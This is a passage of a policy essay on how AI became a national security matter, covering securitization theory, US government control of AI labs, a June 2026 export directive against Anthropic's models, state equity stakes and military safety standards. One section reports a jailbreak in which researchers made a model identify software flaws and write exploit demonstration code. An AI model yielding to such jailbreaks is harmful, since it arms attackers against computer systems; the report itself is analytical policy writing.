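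The sharpest of several objections from readers of the critique concerned Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure. For Sears, macrosecuritization fails when a legitimate speaker calls something an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger. The critique had called national securitization "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to such failures. One reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and the critics conceded that their wording was poor. Under Sears's definition, a failure always leaves people exposed, but the definition does not settle whether national securitization caused the failure, which is the claim a sceptic should contest.

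Studies of this kind can also become circular. If a historian decides which story prevailed in 1946 by looking at whether the great powers cooperated, the finding that national securitization prevents cooperation can never turn out false. To avoid this, the historian has to judge what leaders believed from what they said and wrote before they decided. Even then, leaders who have already decided against cooperation may describe the other side as a threat to justify themselves.

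Other readers asked what the alternative was. The critics had argued that governments could come to see AI as a danger to all of humanity, but had not shown that this was likely. In mid-2024, when Donald Trump's return to the presidency looked probable, one reader thought that national security officials might be the only people who could interest Republicans in AI safety. The same reader favoured approaching those officials, but expected that doing so would "more or less inevitably" lead to a government project. This is a guess, though a notable one from a supporter of the approach. Some of the disagreement is also about how hard it is to make AI safe, since someone who expects the work to take decades has less reason than Aschenbrenner to value a lead of a year or two.

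Aschenbrenner dismisses pausing in a few words, and his critics are right that he does not show that a state project is inevitable. That does not mean a humanity-wide agreement was possible instead. Both sides relied on forecasts of what politicians would accept.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Predictions of securitization can also bring it about without persuading anybody that the threat is real. A bank can fail because depositors expect others to withdraw their money, even if each thinks the bank is sound. In early 2025, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* described a similar process in AI policy. It responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing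 AI by threatening sabotage. Like Aschenbrenner, they assumed that the security services would soon play a leading part.

Leicht uses the word securitization more loosely than Sears. For him, AI becomes more securitized whenever decisions about it move from civilian and commercial hands into national security ones, even if nobody declares an emergency. His scale runs from consumer electronics through energy production to nuclear weapons.

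Several groups gain by predicting such a shift. Leading AI developers could build exclusive ties with the government, along with security systems too expensive for new competitors to match. Defence technology companies could win decades-long contracts. Safety advocates could hope for rules that Republicans would never impose on an ordinary commercial product but might accept for a strategic one. Leicht suspects that some people also predict state intervention simply because it is a vivid way of saying that AI will be important.

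Everyone else then has a reason to adapt. A think tank that expects security arguments to prevail rewrites its proposals as security proposals, and money and draft legislation follow, until officials find that most of the advice they receive assumes the shift has happened. Leicht joked, "Quick, rename the safety institute!" a few weeks after Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Those who adapt may privately doubt the threat, so showing that they are insincere does not rebut Leicht. The mechanism is also hard to confirm, because a sensible person would adapt in the same way to a shift that was coming anyway.

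Leicht thought in early 2025 that the shift was avoidable, and gave evidence that it had hardly begun. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, and it showed no sign of hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although he could easily have promoted its military value. The Chinese Communist Party's interest in AI companies resembled its interest in carmakers, and was much weaker than its interest in arms manufacturers.

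Leicht also saw obstacles. Investors were funding AI progress because they expected commercial returns, which government control would put in doubt. Competition was already pushing the labs forward. The technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the state to stay out and spend less. And current systems seemed to him far more useful to business than to the military, because military operations demand much greater reliability than office work. He admitted that he might be wrong about all this, and that an external shock could overwhelm the obstacles.

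His picture of an uninterested government is out of date, as the official accusations over distillation in 2026 show. But the agencies' September advisory left decisions with the companies, so by Leicht's definition it securitized very little. The directive and executive order that the US government issued in June 2026 are a better test of securitization because they concern who controls the technology. If the press reports about security at OpenAI and Anthropic are right, the government had still not imposed the protection Aschenbrenner wants.

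The low military value of AI is the obstacle that has weakened most clearly. Reliability matters less in hacking than on a battlefield, because an intruder whose first attempt fails can usually try again. A government that noticed what recent models can do against networks and encryption would have become more interested in AI without hearing any prophecy. Leicht's later explanation in *Locked Down*, that labs and officials are drifting into control without malice, also depends less on prophecy.

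### Capability as the rival explanation

Capable AI may draw in security agencies whatever safety advocates say. The security hawk whom Leicht sketches in *Locked Down* thinks so, and an agency that already breaks codes hardly needs persuading to want a model that can do the same. On this view, the security frame only describes what agencies are already doing.

The order of events gives this explanation some support. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. Sears had finished his thesis by then, and it already counted AI among the failures. The recent campaign about stolen weights did not cause Washington and Beijing to treat AI as a contest, although earlier writing by people in the same community could have contributed.

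Strategic value alone does not decide who controls a technology. Leicht points to phones, computers and the internet, which states rely on heavily but private companies mostly provide. The internet is a more mixed example than he suggests, because the US Defense Department paid for its forerunner and intelligence agencies have tapped it on a huge scale. Even so, companies continued to own the networks and the public continued to argue about them openly. Security agencies were bound to take an interest in the internet, but how they became involved depended on law, commerce and politics.

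Nuclear weapons are a second reason to doubt that capability alone determines how governments treat a technology. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using them developed after 1945. American officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Korea in 1953 but not in the Gulf War of 1991, although the weapons were no less powerful by then and officials could have made a military case for small ones. If she is right, what people say about a weapon can change what governments do with it. Other scholars dispute her account, and fear of setting a precedent might explain the same restraint.

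Both explanations may therefore be partly true. AI's capabilities could decide whether security agencies become involved, while the way people talk about AI affects which agencies do, under what rules, and how much outsiders may see. If so, a critic of the security frame should expect it to influence how the state gets involved more than whether it does.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The simplest way to test whether the security frame or model capability drives policy is to look at when new measures appear. Measures driven by the frame should follow successful campaigns, even in years when models improve little, while measures driven by capability should follow new abilities, even when campaigners are quiet. The two explanations are hard to separate because campaigns and abilities have grown together, since each new model gives campaigners new material.

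Anthropic and OpenAI complained about distillation two months before the White House memo and seven months before the agencies' advisory, a clearer sequence than most. This order is consistent with the companies' claim causing the official one, but the agencies may have been watching the copying long before they spoke. The companies were also protecting a product, so the sequence does not show that safety advocates persuaded anyone.

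Officials' stated reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because officials choose reasons that suit their audience. A senator who already wants tighter control of AI companies can quote a safety researcher to look impartial. Private documents are more useful, especially drafts that show whether an argument was introduced before or after the decision. Historians have such papers for Truman's choices about the bomb, but researchers studying current AI policy mostly have public texts.

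Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that framing AI as a national security issue "has prompted" the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA to become involved in overseeing it. Their method cannot establish this, because they coded words in public texts and did not trace any decision. It does show which themes appear together. The code for "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while "risk" appeared with "regulation" 66 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mainly about risk, and a 2024 State Department statement used no security argument. This variation between institutions fits the rival explanation well, since an agency that becomes involved for its own reasons will describe AI in its own terms.

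Comparing countries could help more, because the safety community is influential in some and not in others. Guo and Zhang argue that governments in the United States, the European Union and China all took up the claim that AI is dangerous, and that each handled it through its own institutions and produced a different kind of rule. To identify each system's mechanisms, they measured how strongly terms in the policy texts were linked to other well-linked terms, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the European texts, "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets legal requirements, scored 0.455. "Education" led the American list at 0.437, followed by employment and finance. In the Chinese texts, "generated content" scored 0.484, followed by words for labelling it. None of the top five terms in any list concerned espionage or defence.

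If Guo and Zhang's interpretation is right, a claim of threat does not determine what measures follow. The same alarm can lead to product certificates in Brussels and content labels in Beijing. But by their account all three governments had heard the alarm, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it. They also acknowledge that written policy may differ from practice.

A better comparison would vary the claim of threat while holding capability roughly constant, but few countries allow this. China is the most informative because Western safety advocates have little influence on its government. If the Communist Party begins to treat its AI companies like arms manufacturers as their models improve, capability is probably the reason. The test would still be imperfect, since Chinese officials read American strategy papers and may be reacting to them. In that case, American claims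 of threat would be self-fulfilling in another way.

Correlations between leaders' language and results are hard to interpret. In *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, Kivimäki (2025) measured how far US presidents' papers framed issues in terms of security or peace, and compared this with American success in reducing organised violence. He found no support for the belief that security framing helps. However, he studied war, not AI, and presidents may talk most about security when a conflict is going badly for other reasons. This second problem would also affect a count of how often officials mention Chinese spies before they impose a rule.

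An experiment avoids this by assigning the language at random. Researchers could show everyone the same proposal, such as requiring security clearances for staff at AI labs. One group would read that the rule protects models from Chinese spies, another that it keeps dangerous systems from escaping control, and a third would read no justification. Differences in support would then come from the framing alone. Asking about further measures, such as state ownership or a treaty with China, would show whether the espionage argument also changes support for policies other than clearances. If about half of each group supports the rule, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per group to reliably detect a five-point difference between two groups.

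The public is not the audience that decides most AI policy, though, so congressional staff would be a better sample, but a much smaller one. With 400 staff split into two equal groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, and a much smaller shift could decide a close committee vote.

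## Government control and ownership of AI companies

A company can test its own models or pay someone else to do it, but it cannot buy everything it would need to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Only the government knows what its spies have learned about a planned attack, and only the government can check job applicants against intelligence files or post soldiers around a data centre. A lab that wants to reach RAND's fifth security level will therefore have to ask the government for help.

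Help of this kind comes with conditions. An intelligence agency shares secrets only with people who hold security clearances, in rooms it has approved. American defence contractors already work this way under the National Industrial Security Program, in which the government investigates their staff and inspects their sites. A contractor that loses its approval also loses its classified work. An AI company that rebuilt its offices and replaced some of its researchers to meet such rules would find it hard to refuse the agency's next request, which might concern which customers it serves or which models it releases.

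Lockheed Martin, though, has lived under these rules for decades and still belongs to private shareholders. The conditions themselves give the state a say over people and buildings. Before the state controls products or profits, officials have to want that control and have a legal means of getting it. In the United States, the possible steps run from advice to ownership:

| Step | What the government does | Legal tool | Position in December 2026 |
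|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intelligence | Warns companies about attackers and software flaws | Agencies' ordinary powers; a clearinghouse under the June executive order | In use |
| Standards | Publishes tests and security requirements | Voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which a contract or a law can make binding | Voluntary for AI labs |
| Pre-release access | Examines a model before other outsiders get it | Executive Order 14409, by agreement with the developer | Voluntary |
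| Binding orders | Forbids a company to supply a model without a licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Used against Anthropic for 18 days |
| Equity stakes | Becomes a shareholder | A deal with the company | Under discussion |
| Ownership | Takes the company over | An act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment | Proposals only |

A government can skip steps or take several at once. In June 2026, the Trump administration moved from voluntary access to a binding order in ten days. In the same weeks, the president was talking about shares in AI companies for quite different reasons.

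### The executive order of 2 June

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about hacking. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. These steps are optional, and Trump expressly ruled out using the provisions to create a mandatory licence.

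Trump named protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries as one of the order's aims, but the order contains almost none of the protection Aschenbrenner describes. None of its instructions requires a lab to guard its weights better. The order requires agencies to harden their own networks, the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate the repair of software flaws, and prosecutors to pursue people who hack with AI. The security conditions in the access provisions cover the models the government borrows.

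The law firm Ropes & Gray says in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a lasting system for reviewing models before release. Companies also have commercial reasons to volunteer, since giving the government early access can help a lab win contracts and keep newer competitors out, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The analysis compares the order with the European Union's AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office require access to a model under published rules. American developers can refuse access, but the threshold that the NSA applies is not public.

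### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

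Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A jailbreak prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

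The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic replied that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company later ran the same tasks on other models, all of them could produce the demonstration that had caused the alarm, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers can repeat the test. The government has published no technical evidence.

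The government may have had another reason to act. One anonymous source familiar with the matter told Reed Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). If the suspicion was correct, it would explain why the government acted so fast over a jailbreak that looked minor.

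The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in private that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

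The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited in his letter concerns military intelligence users from a listed set of countries, yet he barred all foreign nationals, including those of American allies. The harder problem is whether answering a customer's question exports anything. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Fable users get replies to their prompts without seeing the weights or the source code.

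The department's best answer would probably be that, because of the risk of distillation, letting foreigners query a model amounts to releasing its technology. Anthropic has been among the most vocal in warning about distillation, so the government could cite the company's own words to justify shutting it down. The essay finds the argument weak, because export rules do not treat finished software as a release of its source code, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the software. At least one customer sued, on 23 June, but the department lifted the order a week later.

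Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is more willing to accept that the government had a plausible legal basis. He also shows that the directive poorly fits a concern about weights. Export law covers a model's weights more clearly than anything else about it, because the weights are the technology. But Fable's weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would have affected only the foreign employees who work with them, not customers. The Biden administration had put weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department removed them in May 2025 and improvised a control on access a year later.

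The directive therefore came from fear of what foreigners might do with a working model, not from a theft, and it required nothing that would make theft harder. It was still a clear case of national securitization, since Lutnick claimed a threat to the nation and used an exceptional measure to meet it. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a Russian officer, but the directive distinguished between Americans and foreigners because that is the only distinction export law makes.

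A government that can command an AI developer has a very effective checkpoint while the developer keeps a model on its own servers, but it has no such checkpoint for an open-weight model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a common criticism of export controls on software, that controls work only where physical goods pass through a checkpoint, but Anthropic shut off access worldwide within hours.

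### How the June dispute ended

On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stopped the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

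Anthropic committed at the same time to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard. None of these four commitments specifically mentions guarding weights. The company described them as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to a list of steps. In September he told Axios that his department now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

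A binding order helped the government obtain the kind of early access that Trump had made optional ten days earlier. Anthropic might have agreed to much of this anyway, but other labs watched it happen, and a company that knows an official can switch off its main product has good reason to volunteer early access. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) is aptly titled, because the government can still send another such letter.

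Safety advocates had some part in this, though not through the argument about theft. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay saying the government should have the power to block a model whose risks outside assessors judged unacceptable. He got the blocking power, but not the protection he had also requested against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The administration was also in a bitter fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, so hostility to the company may explain some of the haste. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

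### The case that control will stay limited

In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. If government control had been increasing steadily since June, the next step would probably have been a licence for every frontier model. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as internal and external auditors to assess safety, and adds that it left later regulation possible. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", and asking the labs to choose their own auditors suggests that his administration does not intend to take them over.

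The June order was also short-lived, for a reason that supports Leicht's argument that commercial interests hold back state control. According to Rozenshtein, the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A state that relies on private investors to fund AI has to limit how often it alarms them.

The political barriers Leicht described have held up less well. He expected resistance from the technology investors in Trump's coalition, citing the strategic cryptocurrency reserve, which allies of the president watered down even though some stood to profit from it. Sacks, one of those investors, nevertheless defended the June directive. In November he predicted that a Democratic system for approving models would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds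 Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Opposition to state control seems to depend a good deal on which party is in power.

Cost, the other political barrier Leicht identified, is still a barrier to outright purchase. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, half of the company would have cost $426 billion. But Leicht assumed that the government would have to pay for a stake.

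### Public stakes and seizure

In June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, which would create "almost a partnership with the American public". In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By July OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, regards the offer as a payment to avoid political attack. Fear of the government may lead a company to give it shares for free, which would remove much of the cost barrier to government ownership.

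The control a government gains from a stake in a company depends more on the stake's terms than on its size. The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, partly by converting grants it had already promised, and agreed to leave most decisions to the board. At US Steel it holds a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI on the same terms as the Intel stake would give officials little say over its models. But it would give the government a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, which may make regulators more reluctant to delay the company's products.

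Supporters of these stakes talk about wealth and hardly mention spies. Trump spoke of making the public rich. Senator Bernie Sanders, at the opposite end of politics, wants the public to own half of the large AI companies.

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further than Sanders in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He wants the state to take AI companies from their owners without compensation, arguing that a handful of oligarchs should not hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He treats this as a question of sovereignty. He also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, so his support for public ownership comes from distrust of the institutions that the security frame would strengthen. He draws some of his evidence from the safety community, citing an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade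 above 10 percent, and asks why anyone would leave such a technology in private hands.

Ackerman proposes to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others, but the act would be a weak basis for seizing a company. It once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could nationalize an AI company, but it would probably have to compensate the owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes.

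Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, and argues that both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competition. His main objection is that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work, and that competing firms find out by trying. He argues that once the government is a part-owner, officials have to decide which firms and methods deserve support, and will protect the firms the government partly owns. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

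Thierer's argument is strongest against a government stake in one favoured company and weaker against an equal stake in all of them, because that would not require officials to pick winners. He traces the return of calls for nationalization in 2026 to Anthropic's warning that an earlier version of Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release. If he is right, claims about how dangerous the models are do more to encourage state involvement than claims about who might steal them.

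### A single national project

The most complete form of state control would merge the leading labs into one government-led effort. Aschenbrenner expects such an effort, which he calls the Project. The case for it is stronger than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. A merger would end the race among American labs, which could otherwise use up any lead over China. It would also give the security services only one organization to guard and put the decisions in the hands of elected officials, whom voters can remove.

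*Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, a late 2024 essay from the research group Forethought, tentatively concludes that there should not, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. Whoever directed it would have no rival with comparable systems, and few outsiders could judge what the project was doing. A president who wanted to escape elections or courts could find such a project very useful.

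The June dispute illustrates a practical objection to a single project. When Lutnick's order took Fable 5 offline, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. Under a single project, a mistaken order of that kind would have left them with nothing comparable, and if an official had wrongly decided to release something dangerous, there would have been no competitor to judge differently. The order also came from one department, which relied on disputed technical evidence. A large project would presumably have more careful procedures, but the same people would be at the top.

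It is unclear how much government control would improve security. One site is easier to guard than several, but a rival would try harder to get in, and a spy who succeeded would find everything in one place. Leicht doubts that state direction would keep America ahead. He observed that China was catching up quickly in many technologies that the American military controls, while the United States still led in AI, which it had left to companies. The comparison is loose, since China also made rapid progress in cars and batteries, where the American military had little influence.

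Leicht also warns that securitization is irreversible, but the history of nuclear technology is more mixed. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over nuclear materials and the plants that produced them. Eight years later it let private companies own reactors under licence, though the government never gave up control of nuclear weapons. This suggests that a state might return commercial AI to private hands but keep military AI permanently.

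The case for merging AI labs into a single project depends heavily on whether the government could make several labs slow down together. If it could enforce rules on testing and pace at all of them, the rules would end much of the domestic race without a merger, and the main remaining reasons for a single project would be funding and security. If the labs could always evade such rules, a merger would look more attractive to people who care about safety.

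### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. According to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026), they will be able to summon executives and demand documents, but the party is divided on AI, and any law needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In an NBC News exit poll cited in the article, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

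Most of the Democrats' plans concern safety testing, legal liability and energy prices. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test the leading models. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown. This agency would have far more power over companies than anything in Trump's June order. But El-Sayed justifies it by the danger AI poses to everyone, and he wants a treaty with China.

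Espionage remains part of the debate. AP reports that the sense of urgency in Congress grew in early December after two hearings about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy. Lawmakers feared the relationship could have helped advanced chips reach Beijing. Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded that technology companies cannot police themselves and that Congress must pass laws. She used a spy scandal to argue for ordinary regulation, which is some evidence that such a scandal need not lead to secrecy or state ownership.

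The bill with the best prospects may be one that Republican leaders began negotiating before the election. According to Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing letting the government block models it considers unsafe and letting companies challenge the decision in federal court. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to throttle, suspend or shut down an AI product. Either bill would give officials clearer power to stop a model than Lutnick had in June, and the Senate proposal would also give a company in Anthropic's position a way to challenge the order in court. As of early December, AP found no consensus in Congress on which of these ideas could become law.

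## Military use and military safety standards

The bills before Congress would let officials stop a model, while in early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the power to use one without the limits its developer had set. Framing AI as a security issue could help the Pentagon get that power. If AI is a strategic asset that the nation must guard, the armed forces are the obvious choice to guard it, and it is hard to explain why they should not also use it. Someone then has to decide how reliable an AI system must be before soldiers depend on it.

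### Risk thresholds

Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and weapons cannot remove every danger, so they work to a risk threshold, the highest level of risk that people may accept before someone must act. A threshold makes sense only for a particular use, because an error rate that nobody notices in a spelling checker would be intolerable in an autopilot.

The American armed forces use a safety standard called MIL-STD-882. Under its 2012 edition, engineers rate each hazard for severity, from negligible to catastrophic (which includes any death), and for probability, from frequent to improbable (less than one chance in a million over an item's life, on the sample scale). A table combines the two ratings into a level of risk. Engineers try to remove the hazard through design, and rely on warnings and training only where design fails. An official must then accept any remaining risk, and higher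 risks require more senior officials. The armed forces can therefore field something very dangerous, as long as an identifiable person is accountable for accepting the risk.

This scheme doesn't work well for software, because nobody can calculate a new program's failure rate from historical data. The standard therefore requires more analysis and testing for programs that have more control over dangerous equipment.

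### How looser tests could replace safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers and safety organizations are weakening risk thresholds. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the technology industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, comparable to the risks of daily life. He did not treat the arms race with the Soviet Union, then under way, as a reason to do without a limit.

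Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no legislature or international body has decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. In their account, developers and safety organizations have relied on their own judgment instead, which they justify by citing a race with China and the danger that AI poses to humanity's existence. They then replace established tests with new ones but keep the old names. Officials who recognize the names assume the new tests provide the same assurance, and they approve systems that would have failed a traditional review. As a result, the armed forces adopt AI faster and at a lower standard, which may spread to policing, energy and border control. Khlaaf and Myers West call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because unreliable systems could cause the United States to lose the advantage over China that the haste was meant to protect.

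Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is the safety case, which in traditional engineering is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. The engineers know the threshold beforehand and have to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework for frontier models instead uses a safety case to help set the threshold. Anthropic's policy describes a case that its models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but doesn't define catastrophe or give a numerical threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about general benchmarks. They argue that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general, and see no reason why a score on a general benchmark should qualify a model to pick targets.

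They illustrate a proper threshold with safety integrity levels. A system at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when called upon, and a system at the highest level at most one time in 10,000. If an intelligence unit had a model translate 1,000 intercepted messages, and each serious mistranslation counted as a failure, the lowest level would allow up to 100 failures and the highest would allow about one failure in every ten such batches.

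One of the redefinitions of "safety" that the paper criticizes includes keeping a model's capabilities from spreading, which is a goal of lab security. Even if a lab achieved this completely by securing its weights, the model could still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that armies using commercial models inherit their weaknesses, such as training data that an enemy has poisoned. Securing the weights of a trained model does not undo that poisoning.

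### Documented and inferred

Anyone can verify the change in vocabulary by comparing the labs' published policies with older engineering texts. But the labs wrote those policies to govern their own releases, not to certify weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West also document the work of Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. It tested general capabilities, and its work ended in a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They cite press reports that Israel's armed forces used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls when choosing targets in Gaza, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic.

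The claim that talk of a race or of extinction caused any of this is an inference. Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify any weapons programme in which officials lowered a numerical threshold, or any official who gave such talk as the reason. Israel was at war and had its own reasons to hurry. Talk of a race fits the mechanism much better than talk of extinction does, because many people who fear extinction want AI development to slow down.

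Evidence from 2026 supports the part of their argument about racing but points to different people. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, promised to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), says the department now wants suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. MIL-STD-882 is a military standard, not a law, so the board can apparently waive it, although no such waiver is publicly known.

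Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described barriers to testing and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The memo contrasted his "hard-nosed realism" with "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. He used the logic of a race to loosen tests, as Khlaaf and Myers West would predict, but he evidently did not need safety researchers to make that argument.

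### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had willingly supplied the military. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

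These limits were only contractual. The Pentagon and its contractors ran the model on their own systems, where Anthropic could neither see the prompts nor intervene. An army with a legitimate copy of the weights is no more subject to the developer's safeguards outside the model than a thief would be, and its contract is the main remaining constraint.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth ordered similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. The word "lawful" would have restricted the military less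 than it seems to. No American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, and the Pentagon requires human judgment over the use of force only under its own policy, which a secretary can change.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

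Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### Two courts and two statutes

A 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth relied on that law and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also lets agencies exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged the two designations on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

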